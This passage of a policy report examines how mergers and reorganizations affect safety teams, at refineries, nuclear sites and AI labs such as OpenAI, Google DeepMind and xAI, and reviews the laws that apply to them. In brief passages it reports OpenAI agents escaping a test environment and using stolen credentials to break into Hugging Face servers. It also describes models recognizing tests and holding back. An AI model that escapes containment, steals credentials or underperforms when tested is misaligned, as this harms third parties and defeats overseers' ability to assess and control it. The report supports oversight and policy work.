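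Pettitt and colleagues recommend visits of several days, during which specialists inspect the equipment and question the people who run and maintain it. They can also compare the amount of preventive maintenance with the amount of repair work. A ratio of about four to one is a common target, and a much lower one suggests that the plant waits for equipment to break before fixing it. Texas City might well have failed this test in 2003 and 2004, when it spent much of its extra maintenance money on breakdowns.

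A buyer should also find out what the other company does better. Pettitt and colleagues warn that the buyer's safety system normally replaces the acquired company's, even when the acquired company's is better. They work for a consultancy that sells these inspections, so they benefit from recommending more of them. But a chemical engineer who had been through several mergers described similar difficulties in a conference talk, *Integrating Corporate Safety Culture and Process Safety after Merger*. The engineer said that combining the two companies' process safety programs could take many years and that some accidents happened shortly after an acquisition.

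### Do the reviews prevent harm?

When the CSB made its recommendation, it cited a 2002 survey in which only 44% of chemical processing companies included organizational change in their management of change programs. The survey is old, and it doesn't show whether the companies' reviews were any good.

The record under Licence Condition 36 is far too small to show whether the rule has made a disaster less likely. British operators have worked under it for more than 20 years, and no British nuclear site has had a disaster in that time. But Britain has only about three dozen licensed sites, so the record covers fewer than 1,000 site-years.

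There is also little public evidence on how often a review stops or alters a reorganization. ONR expects to settle most problems by discussion and to use its power to halt a change only rarely. Operators may therefore fix weak plans before submitting them, a success that outsiders would not see. Inspectors may also be reluctant to overrule a company on how it organizes itself. A published list of the plans that operators withdrew or changed after talking to ONR would help show how often reviews make a difference.

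The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, an operators' group, credits good control of baselines and organizational change with smooth transitions during mergers and staff cuts. But it was assessing its own members' work and did not compare those members with companies that lacked such controls. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) reports significant safety improvements at refineries under the state's rule, along with continuing upsets. The rule has many parts, and nobody has separated the effect of the organizational reviews from the rest.

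In the best-documented case, the review of BP's plan to combine control-board jobs at Texas City identified the danger and led to changes in the plan, but there was still only one operator at the board when the tower was filled. OSHA's memo covers such failures. Under it, inspectors should consider a citation when a company has reviewed a change but has not taken the necessary safety actions in time.

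### Cost, delay and paperwork

Companies object that reviews are expensive, but acting on the findings often costs more than the review. In the refinery example, keeping nine specialists instead of six for six months would cost about $300,000 if each costs $200,000 a year. The explosion at Texas City cost more than $1.5 billion. If a refinery has one chance in a thousand of such an accident each year, its expected loss is $1.5 million a year. Keeping the extra specialists would pay for itself if it prevented the merger from raising that risk by a fifth for one year, even without counting deaths and injuries. A benefit of that size seems plausible for a badly planned merger. For a well-planned one, the company might spend the money and gain nothing.

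Delaying a reorganization can be dangerous as well as expensive. People who don't know whether they will keep their jobs start looking for others, and the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum notes that a long gap between announcing a change and completing it can damage morale. The usual response is to keep reviews of small changes short and to involve the regulator early in large ones.

Reviewers need to talk to the people whose jobs are at stake, because only they know what their work involves. If managers ask before announcing the plan, they start rumors, but if they wait, they may already have promised the savings. The company can reduce this problem by keeping a baseline record of who does what, started before it has any particular cuts in mind. Keeping the record up to date costs money every year, including years without a reorganization.

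The most serious objection is that reviews become paperwork. The forum's guide warns against arrangements designed for the appearance of compliance, but its own sample form shows how easily this can happen. The form lists the risk that staff will not understand the advantages of a change, so morale will fall and key people will leave. The remedy is a series of presentations and individual meetings, and managers show they have carried it out by citing "meetings in diaries" and feedback that they have recorded and acted on. The form has no column for whether the remedy worked, so a manager could complete every box even if the key people left. Some operators do track staff turnover to find out. The form's wording also implies that the change has advantages that staff have missed, when they may have noticed a real danger.

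ONR's *LC 36*, an inspection guide updated in April 2026, tells inspectors to interview workers as well as executives and to check that people can do the jobs they hold. Inspectors also look at whether the board is willing to delay a reorganization if the company lacks the people or skills to carry it out safely.

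## What has happened to safety teams when AI labs merge or reorganize

AI labs seldom change owners, but some reorganize their safety teams almost every year. A new owner can replace a lab's policies and the people who approve its releases. An internal reorganization usually changes who the safety staff report to, which hazards they cover and how many stay.

### Labs that merged or changed owners

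The first large merger of AI labs took place within Google. In April 2023 the company combined its research group Google Brain with DeepMind, a London lab it had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, took charge of the combined lab, Google DeepMind.

Its formal safety work then expanded. In early 2024 the lab set up an organization for safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). That April, Google moved its responsible AI teams into the lab to bring them closer to the people building the models. In May the lab published a framework for testing whether its models were becoming dangerous. One of its safety teams reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year. AI labs were growing quickly with or without mergers, so the merger may not have caused the team's growth, but it did not prevent it. The new policies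 did not always work smoothly. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a summary of the model's safety tests.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the roughly 70 staff of Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi, without buying the company. It paid Inflection about $650 million, largely to license its models. Inflection kept Pi but lost most of the people who had built it, and its former staff now worked under Microsoft's safety rules. Two months later, Inflection signed international safety commitments for developers of the most capable models, though it soon stopped trying to build them. The fairest test of the deal would be whether anyone left at Inflection could explain and repair Pi's safeguards.

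SpaceX bought xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026. Elon Musk ran both companies, so he remained in charge of the lab. It took the name SpaceXAI five months later (Moon, 2026, *xAI Is Now Officially Known As SpaceXAI*). Two of xAI's co-founders announced their departures within about ten days of the deal, and former employees complained to The Verge that the company neglected safety.

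xAI's safety problems began before its merger with SpaceX in February 2026. Fortune reported in July 2025 that xAI had released Grok 4 without any safety reports. The company published a summary of its tests and a risk management framework the following month. To find out whether the merger made things better or worse, researchers would have to compare how thoroughly xAI tested its models, and how many people did the testing, before and after the merger.

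In August 2026 SpaceX also bought Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. Cursor has relied heavily on other labs' models, so those labs did much of the safety testing behind its product. If SpaceX uses Cursor's engineers and data to train its own models, its safety staff will have more to test.

### OpenAI's reorganizations

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has closed or rearranged safety teams repeatedly without changing hands.

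| Date | Change | Who took over the work |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment team closed | Other research teams |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness team closed | Other teams |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment team closed | Other teams |
| Early July 2026 | Safety teams placed under a research executive | The same teams |
| Late July 2026 | Preparedness work divided by subject; OpenAI denies disbanding the team | Senior staff in existing teams |

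OpenAI created the Superalignment team in 2023 to study how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but according to later press reports the team never received that much. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had lost out to new products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

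OpenAI put John Schulman, one of its founders, in charge of alignment research, but he left for Anthropic, a rival lab, that August. Fortune (2024) named seven more researchers who had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and that nearly half had left. That is a larger share than Kim found among acquired employees a year after a deal, but Kokotajlo was a critic, and his figure is an estimate for a small group. Leike also joined Anthropic, so OpenAI lost his and Schulman's knowledge, but the safety research field kept it.

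The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. OpenAI closed the team when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) describes a later dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in stages in 2019. In 2025 the company presented the caution behind that release as part of an older way of thinking. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that it had been an early example of the gradual approach OpenAI now favored. OpenAI may simply have changed its interpretation, but a company will find it harder to judge whether a precaution is still necessary when its former staff dispute why it was taken.

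The Mission Alignment team did less technical safety work than its name suggests. Its six or seven members mainly helped staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission, so its closure is weak evidence of how well the company tests its models. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and left in July, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

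The July 2026 changes affected more important work. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 and run its safety systems group for two years, was leaving. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan notes that OpenAI had now put its safety organization under a research leader twice in less than two years.

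### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Preparedness team tested whether OpenAI's models could help cause a catastrophe, for example by making it easier to build a biological weapon. It also designed ways to prevent such a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

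Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both sides agree the work was divided by subject, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree mostly about whether a group organized this way is still a team. For safety, it matters more whether anyone still combines the results. A model might be slightly below the danger level in both hacking and self-improvement, yet be more dangerous than either result suggests because it could use one skill to extend the other. Jain could notice this if she has the time and staff. BP also had an adviser responsible for process safety after it dispersed Amoco's central group, but that adviser worked alone.

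OpenAI divided the team a few weeks after its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was still investigating the incident while it reassigned responsibility for dangerous capabilities.

### The October 2026 firings

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an AI-testing nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

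OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details.

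The researchers denied wrongdoing in a four-page letter to three of the company's oversight and advisory bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping advanced models possible to monitor and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three denied leaking to the press concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

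Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has secrets to protect and may have legal reasons not to discuss individual employees, while the researchers have their reputations to defend. Achiam wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information mattered a great deal in judging such a damaging step.

The firings could discourage reporting even if OpenAI was justified. A just culture, in Reason's sense, requires that people know which acts their employer will punish. A researcher at OpenAI can't learn from either side's public account which messages to an outside auditor the company would punish. OpenAI could make this clearer by publishing its rules for such contacts, without saying anything about the three people. The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access,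 and people can check for this in future audits.

### Robinson's comparison with nuclear power and aviation

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. On October 3 he explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", in which he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

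OpenAI releases its systems gradually and strengthens their safeguards when problems appear. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson thought this approach guaranteed periodic failures, and that the failures were growing along with the models' abilities. He wanted AI labs to work more like nuclear plants and airlines, with several layers of safeguards so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he blamed recent mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him describing his colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices.

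OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

The comparison is useful but limited. Airlines and nuclear operators also learned much of what they know from accidents, and they understand what they are trying to prevent far better than AI labs do. An engineer can calculate the temperature at which reactor fuel melts, whereas Robinson himself complained that the AI industry had not defined alignment.

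Researchers were arguing about this before Robinson resigned. In 2022 Achiam said that people worried about AI catastrophe were foolish to ignore high-reliability engineering. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* answers that writing detailed specifications for AGI now would waste time. But it also says that the criticism has some truth, and that it counts against OpenAI and the other companies racing to build AGI. Layers of safeguards and careful control of test environments do not require a complete specification, so a lab could adopt that part of Robinson's proposal immediately.

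Robinson also wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. Growth alone could produce this, without heavy turnover. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, only about 9% of its employees will have been there for at least three and a half years. Such a company would still have few people who remember why its older rules exist.

### What a safety team knows but hasn't written down

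AI labs record more of their work than refineries do. Their tests are computer programs, and researchers can save every answer a model gives. But much of what the staff know about interpreting those answers is probably tacit or unrecorded.

Suppose a team gives a model 100 hacking tasks, and the lab requires stronger safeguards if the model completes 25% of them. It completes 20, so it seems to be under the limit. But the researcher who built the test remembers that no model can complete 30 of the tasks because a simulated login page is broken. The model therefore completed 20 of the 70 working tasks, or 29%, and needs the stronger safeguards. The researcher could have written this down, but may never have had a reason to.

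How to judge whether a model is taking a test seriously is harder to write down. Robinson warned that models are getting better at recognizing tests and might behave differently in real use. A researcher who has read thousands of transcripts may sense that a model is holding back, while a newcomer with the same transcripts and instructions could miss it. Similarly, Polanyi's experienced doctors could recognize a disease from more than a list of symptoms.

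Some safety staff also have an informal veto. The people running a launch might postpone it because one respected researcher says the results look odd, even though no rule lets that person stop it. After a reorganization, a successor may have the same title but less standing with the people running the launch, and this loss wouldn't appear on the organization chart.

Knowledge about AI systems can also go out of date unusually fast. A flaw in a test for a 2024 model may not matter in 2026, whereas Texas City's blowdown drum was dangerous for decades. Losing the person who knew every detail of an old test may therefore do less harm than losing someone who knows how tests tend to go wrong.

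### Inside the research organization or apart from it

Supporters of embedding safety staff in research can point out that researchers have to build many safety measures into a model during training. Safety staff who work with them every day can see early results, suggest a different training method and fix problems before anyone has promised a launch date. A separate team may get the finished model a few weeks before release, when its main choices are to approve it or cause an expensive delay. Esso's engineers were in Melbourne and did not see the frost at Longford, and Boeing's human factors specialists had more influence when they worked closely with pilots and engineers.

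The main argument for a separate safety team is that people find it hard to challenge the manager who decides their pay and promotion. An executive responsible for both research and safety must also weigh one against the other in private. Group Captain Baber was in this position as leader of the Nimrod team. The IAEA's advisers recommended an independent safety unit. A separate team can also compare hazards across projects, as Exelon's headquarters specialists did across its reactors.

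But a separate safety team can still lack influence. Amoco's central process safety group banned new blowdown drums, and Texas City installed one anyway. A lab can also combine the two arrangements by having safety staff work alongside researchers while someone outside research sets their pay and hears their objections. OpenAI has a version of this at board level, where the Safety and Security Committee can delay a release. The committee can use that power only if staff who report to a research executive are willing to tell it about problems.

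### What evidence would tell them apart

A reorganization alone is not evidence of harm. The same people may do the same work with better access to the models, which was Google's stated reason for moving its responsible AI teams. Safety staff also leave for reasons other than reorganization. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT.

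OpenAI has also reorganized so often that an incident there could easily follow a reorganization by coincidence. About two-thirds of the period between May 2024 and November 2026 fell within six months after a change listed in the table above.

It would be more informative to compare how the safety staff worked before and after a change.

| Evidence | If embedding helps | If safety staff lose independence |
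|---|---|---|
| When they first test a model | Earlier in training | No earlier, or with less time before release |
| What happens to their objections | Researchers change the model | Managers overrule them more often |
| What outside testers find | Fewer problems the lab missed | More problems the lab missed |
| Who leaves | Safety staff leave at the same rate as researchers | Experienced safety staff leave faster |

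The number of delayed launches is a less reliable guide. Fewer delays could mean that embedded staff fix problems early or that they have stopped objecting. There are also too few launches for a meaningful comparison. Suppose a separate team would hold back one launch in four and an embedded team one in eight. If each reviewed 12 launches, the number Robinson oversaw, the embedded team would still have about a 30% chance of holding back at least as many as the separate one.

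Outside testers' findings are probably the best of these measures, because they do not depend on the lab's own account of its work. METR or another auditor could test models released before and after a reorganization for the same kinds of problem and count those the lab had missed. The auditor would need similar access both times and someone at the lab who is free to answer its questions.

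## Which safeguards apply when an AI developer merges or reorganizes

Merging American railroads have to plan how to stay safe through the process, and British nuclear sites need their regulator's agreement to a merger. California, New York and the European Union have written safety rules for developers of the most capable AI models, but none requires merging labs to file a comparable plan. Their rules affect mergers and reorganizations mostly through the safety documents that labs have to publish.

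### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A covered company must also publish a safety framework if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The framework explains how the company tests for catastrophic risks, when it adds safeguards and how it makes sure staff carry out these steps. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it breaks its framework.

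The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), has no clause on mergers, so a buyer's duties depend on the form of the deal. If the buyer acquires the lab's shares, the lab is still the developer and must follow its framework until the lab changes it. If the buyer acquires only a model, it didn't train that model, and the law doesn't specify whether any duties transfer. The buyer would probably be covered once it trained the model further, because further training counts toward the computing total, but it could then write its own framework.

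Under SB 53, a new owner can also rewrite an inherited framework immediately. It has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so outsiders may learn of a weaker rule only after it applies. They may not learn of a reorganization at all. The law sets no minimum number of safety staff, and a developer that promises regular testing in its framework can keep that promise with very few testers.

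The law protects people whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. A lab can't punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, whether they report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large labs must also offer a channel for anonymous internal reports and share those reports with directors every quarter.

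If a safety researcher shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This matters in a merger, when managers can cite layoffs as the reason for dismissing a critic. But reports to outside auditors such as METR are not protected, and a complaint that a team has become too small might not count as reporting a specific danger.

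### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its rules on frameworks closely follow California's, including the 30-day deadline for publishing a change. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped the whistleblower protections and outside audits that earlier drafts had included.

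The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office and renew it whenever ownership of a model is transferred. The statement lists the company's main owners, its addresses and people the office can contact, but not who tests the models or whether those testers still work there. The office can consider additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask for a safety plan without a new law.

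### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name. A buyer that starts selling a lab's model as its own would therefore probably take on those duties. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules in August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

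The code comes closest to regulating a reorganization. Its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks companies to state in their frameworks who is responsible for managing serious risks. If those responsibilities change, the company should update the framework, record why, and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. It should also reassess the whole framework if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. A change of owner isn't among the chapter's three examples of such reasons.

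The code also calls for safety teams to have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company can satisfy the part on responsibilities by, among other things, having an executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or products. Someone with Mia Glaese's job at OpenAI, which combines research and safety, could not fill that role. OpenAI could still comply by giving the role to another executive or by showing that a different arrangement works.

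| | Does a buyer inherit the framework? | What must the lab disclose? | Is there a staffing duty? | Are whistleblowers protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if it buys the whole lab; unclear if it buys only a model | Framework changes, within 30 days | No | Yes, safety staff |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | Framework changes and new owners | No | Not by this law |
| EU code | Only while the lab remains a signatory | Framework changes, to the AI Office within five business days | Yes, "appropriate" resources | The code discourages retaliation; the drafters wanted stronger protection |

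### Whether competition authorities can consider safety

Competition authorities can block a merger, but generally not on the grounds that it would weaken a safety team. Under American law, the test is whether the merger may substantially reduce competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would endanger the public. The case shows how reluctant American courts are to weigh safety against competition, though it did not involve a merger.

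Safety can still count as a form of quality. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that rival labs adopt Anthropic's safety practices when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of those practices. If that is right, a competition authority could argue that a merger between two such labs would end useful competition on safety. This would be hard to prove, because the authority would need evidence that customers or recruits choose between labs based on safety.

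Governments can also review some deals for national security risks, especially when the buyer is foreign. These reviews focus on who will control the technology, not on whether the people who test it will stay.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware used charity law to set safety terms for OpenAI's 2025 conversion of its business into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI needed them to accept the conversion because it began as a nonprofit. Under the terms, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests, when they decide on safety and security. Most labs have never been charities, so this power would not apply to them.

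### What the companies have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and start assisting it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a possible trigger. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified. The charter has no plan for combining the two labs' staff and rules, which would have to happen very quickly and at the moment when a mistake would be most dangerous.

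Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of directors (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". A company that closed its checking team without replacing it would break its promise to have one, but the accord creates no legal requirements.

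Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development. None of these is specifically about mergers, but an outside evaluator who had the same access as employees before and after a merger could see whether managers had started to overrule safety staff more often.

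Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. These steps are voluntary, so a new owner or chief executive could reverse them.

Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the AI race and should not be trusted with so much power over the rules. That is a good reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, but not to reject evaluators. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go beyond a federal law in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A state with that freedom could add a merger rule.

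### An illustrative plan for two labs

In this invented example, Lab A buys Lab B. Each lab tests how well its models can hack and requires stronger safeguards when a model's score reaches a limit. Lab A's tasks are harder, so its limit is lower.

| | Score on Lab A's test (limit 20%) | Score on Lab B's test (limit 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 12% | 35% |
| Model 2 | 18% | 56% |
| Model 3 | 31% | 74% |

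Both labs would release Model 1 with ordinary safeguards and add stronger ones to Model 3, but they disagree about Model 2. Combining their rules carelessly would be worse than adopting either set. If the merged lab kept Lab A's harder test but used Lab B's 50% limit, all three models would seem safe enough for ordinary safeguards, including Model 3, which both labs had considered dangerous.

The incident records don't match either, because Lab A records every attempt by a model to leave its test environment, while Lab B records only the attempts that succeed. Lab A logged 40 incidents last year and Lab B logged four, but only five of Lab A's 40 attempts succeeded, so the comparable figures are five and four. If managers adopted Lab B's definition to simplify the records, they would lose the early warnings that failed attempts provide.

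A safety integration plan for the two labs might include the following items.

| Subject | From the day the deal closes | Before the labs relax this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | Name one executive who approves releases and a safety head outside research who can stop them | The board reviews how the two have worked together |
| Tests and limits | Run both labs' tests on every new model and follow the stricter result | Staff compare scores on at least five models, and an outside tester accepts the single limit |
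| Incident records | Keep both archives and log unsuccessful attempts | Staff reclassify the last two years of records |
| People | Assign two people from different teams to each test | A successor interprets a new model's results without help |
| Model security | Let staff open only their old lab's models | Security staff try to break into the combined system |
| Safety resources | Keep staff and computing at their combined level | Two releases go by without a late or shortened test |
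| Outside testers | Continue their access and publish what staff may tell them | Testers examine a model trained by the merged lab |

The conditions depend on models and tests instead of dates because a lab could release several models before a fixed deadline, or none. Double testing and the freeze on safety cuts are the expensive items. They would reduce the savings from the deal, so the labs should write the plan before they settle the price.

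Competition law limits what the labs can tell each other before the deal closes. An outside tester could hold each lab's tests in confidence, run them all on both labs' models and report only where the results conflict.

### How far the comparison with railroads and refineries holds

The example closely resembles what happened at BNSF, which kept two sets of safety procedures after its merger and left some employees unsure which applied. Labs, like refineries, also depend on a few experienced people, and lab executives can promise savings before anyone has counted the safety work.

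Union Pacific can plan to spend three years combining its systems with Norfolk Southern's because a railroad's lines and signals change slowly. An AI test may be obsolete within a year, so merged labs would have to combine their tests much faster.

Safety researchers are also harder to keep than railroad workers. A promise of a job for life, like Union Pacific's, is less valuable to a researcher with offers from rival labs than to a train dispatcher.

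The public could comment on the Conrail safety plans, but hackers might learn from an AI lab's plan how it guards its models. Keeping the plan secret makes it harder for outsiders to check. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting companies remove sensitive details from published documents if they keep the full versions for five years. A regulator could read the full plan while the public read a shorter one.

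But the regulator would have little to compare the plan with, because labs choose their own danger limits instead of following a widely shared rulebook, as railroads do. The EU code calls for "state-of-the-art" methods without setting a number. A regulator could check whether a merged lab had quietly raised its limits, but would struggle to show that the original limits were right.

Accident data won't settle the matter soon. The code's drafters expected it to cover about five to 15 companies. Even 15 labs would provide only 150 lab-years of data in a decade, too few to reliably detect even a doubling of a 10% yearly risk. California's first annual summary of serious incidents is due by January 1, 2027, and New York's a year later, but both states will combine the reports and remove names. Many near-misses will also be left out, because most of the definitions of a critical incident in these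 laws require actual harm.

### Would a merger rule do more harm than good?

One objection is that such a rule would entrench large firms. Suppose a plan takes ten people a year of work and costs $5 million. That is 1% of revenue for a lab that earns $500 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Investors may also be less willing to fund new labs if the labs become harder to sell.

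However, large firms often grow by buying smaller ones, so a rule that slows acquisitions could also restrain the large firms. Legislators could reduce the burden on small labs by making the buyer pay for the plan and by exempting deals in which neither side trains the most capable models.

A rule could also delay deals that would improve safety. A lab that is running out of money may already be losing its safety staff, and a well-run buyer could help it, as Exelon helped the Salem and Hope Creek reactors. Months of uncertainty would drive more people away. Regulators could avoid much of this delay by letting the sale go through but keeping the two labs' release rules separate until the merged lab met the conditions, much as merging airlines keep separate certificates. The seller would get its money on time, and only the buyer's savings from combining the labs would be delayed.

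Companies could also avoid a rule that applied only to purchases by hiring a lab's staff instead of buying the lab, as Microsoft did with Inflection. Britain's competition authority treated that deal as a merger in 2024, before clearing it. A safety rule could likewise apply when a lab hires most of another lab's safety staff. To cover OpenAI's reorganizations, it would also have to apply when a lab closes or divides its own safety team. Britain's Licence Condition 36 covers internal reorganizations of this kind at nuclear sites.
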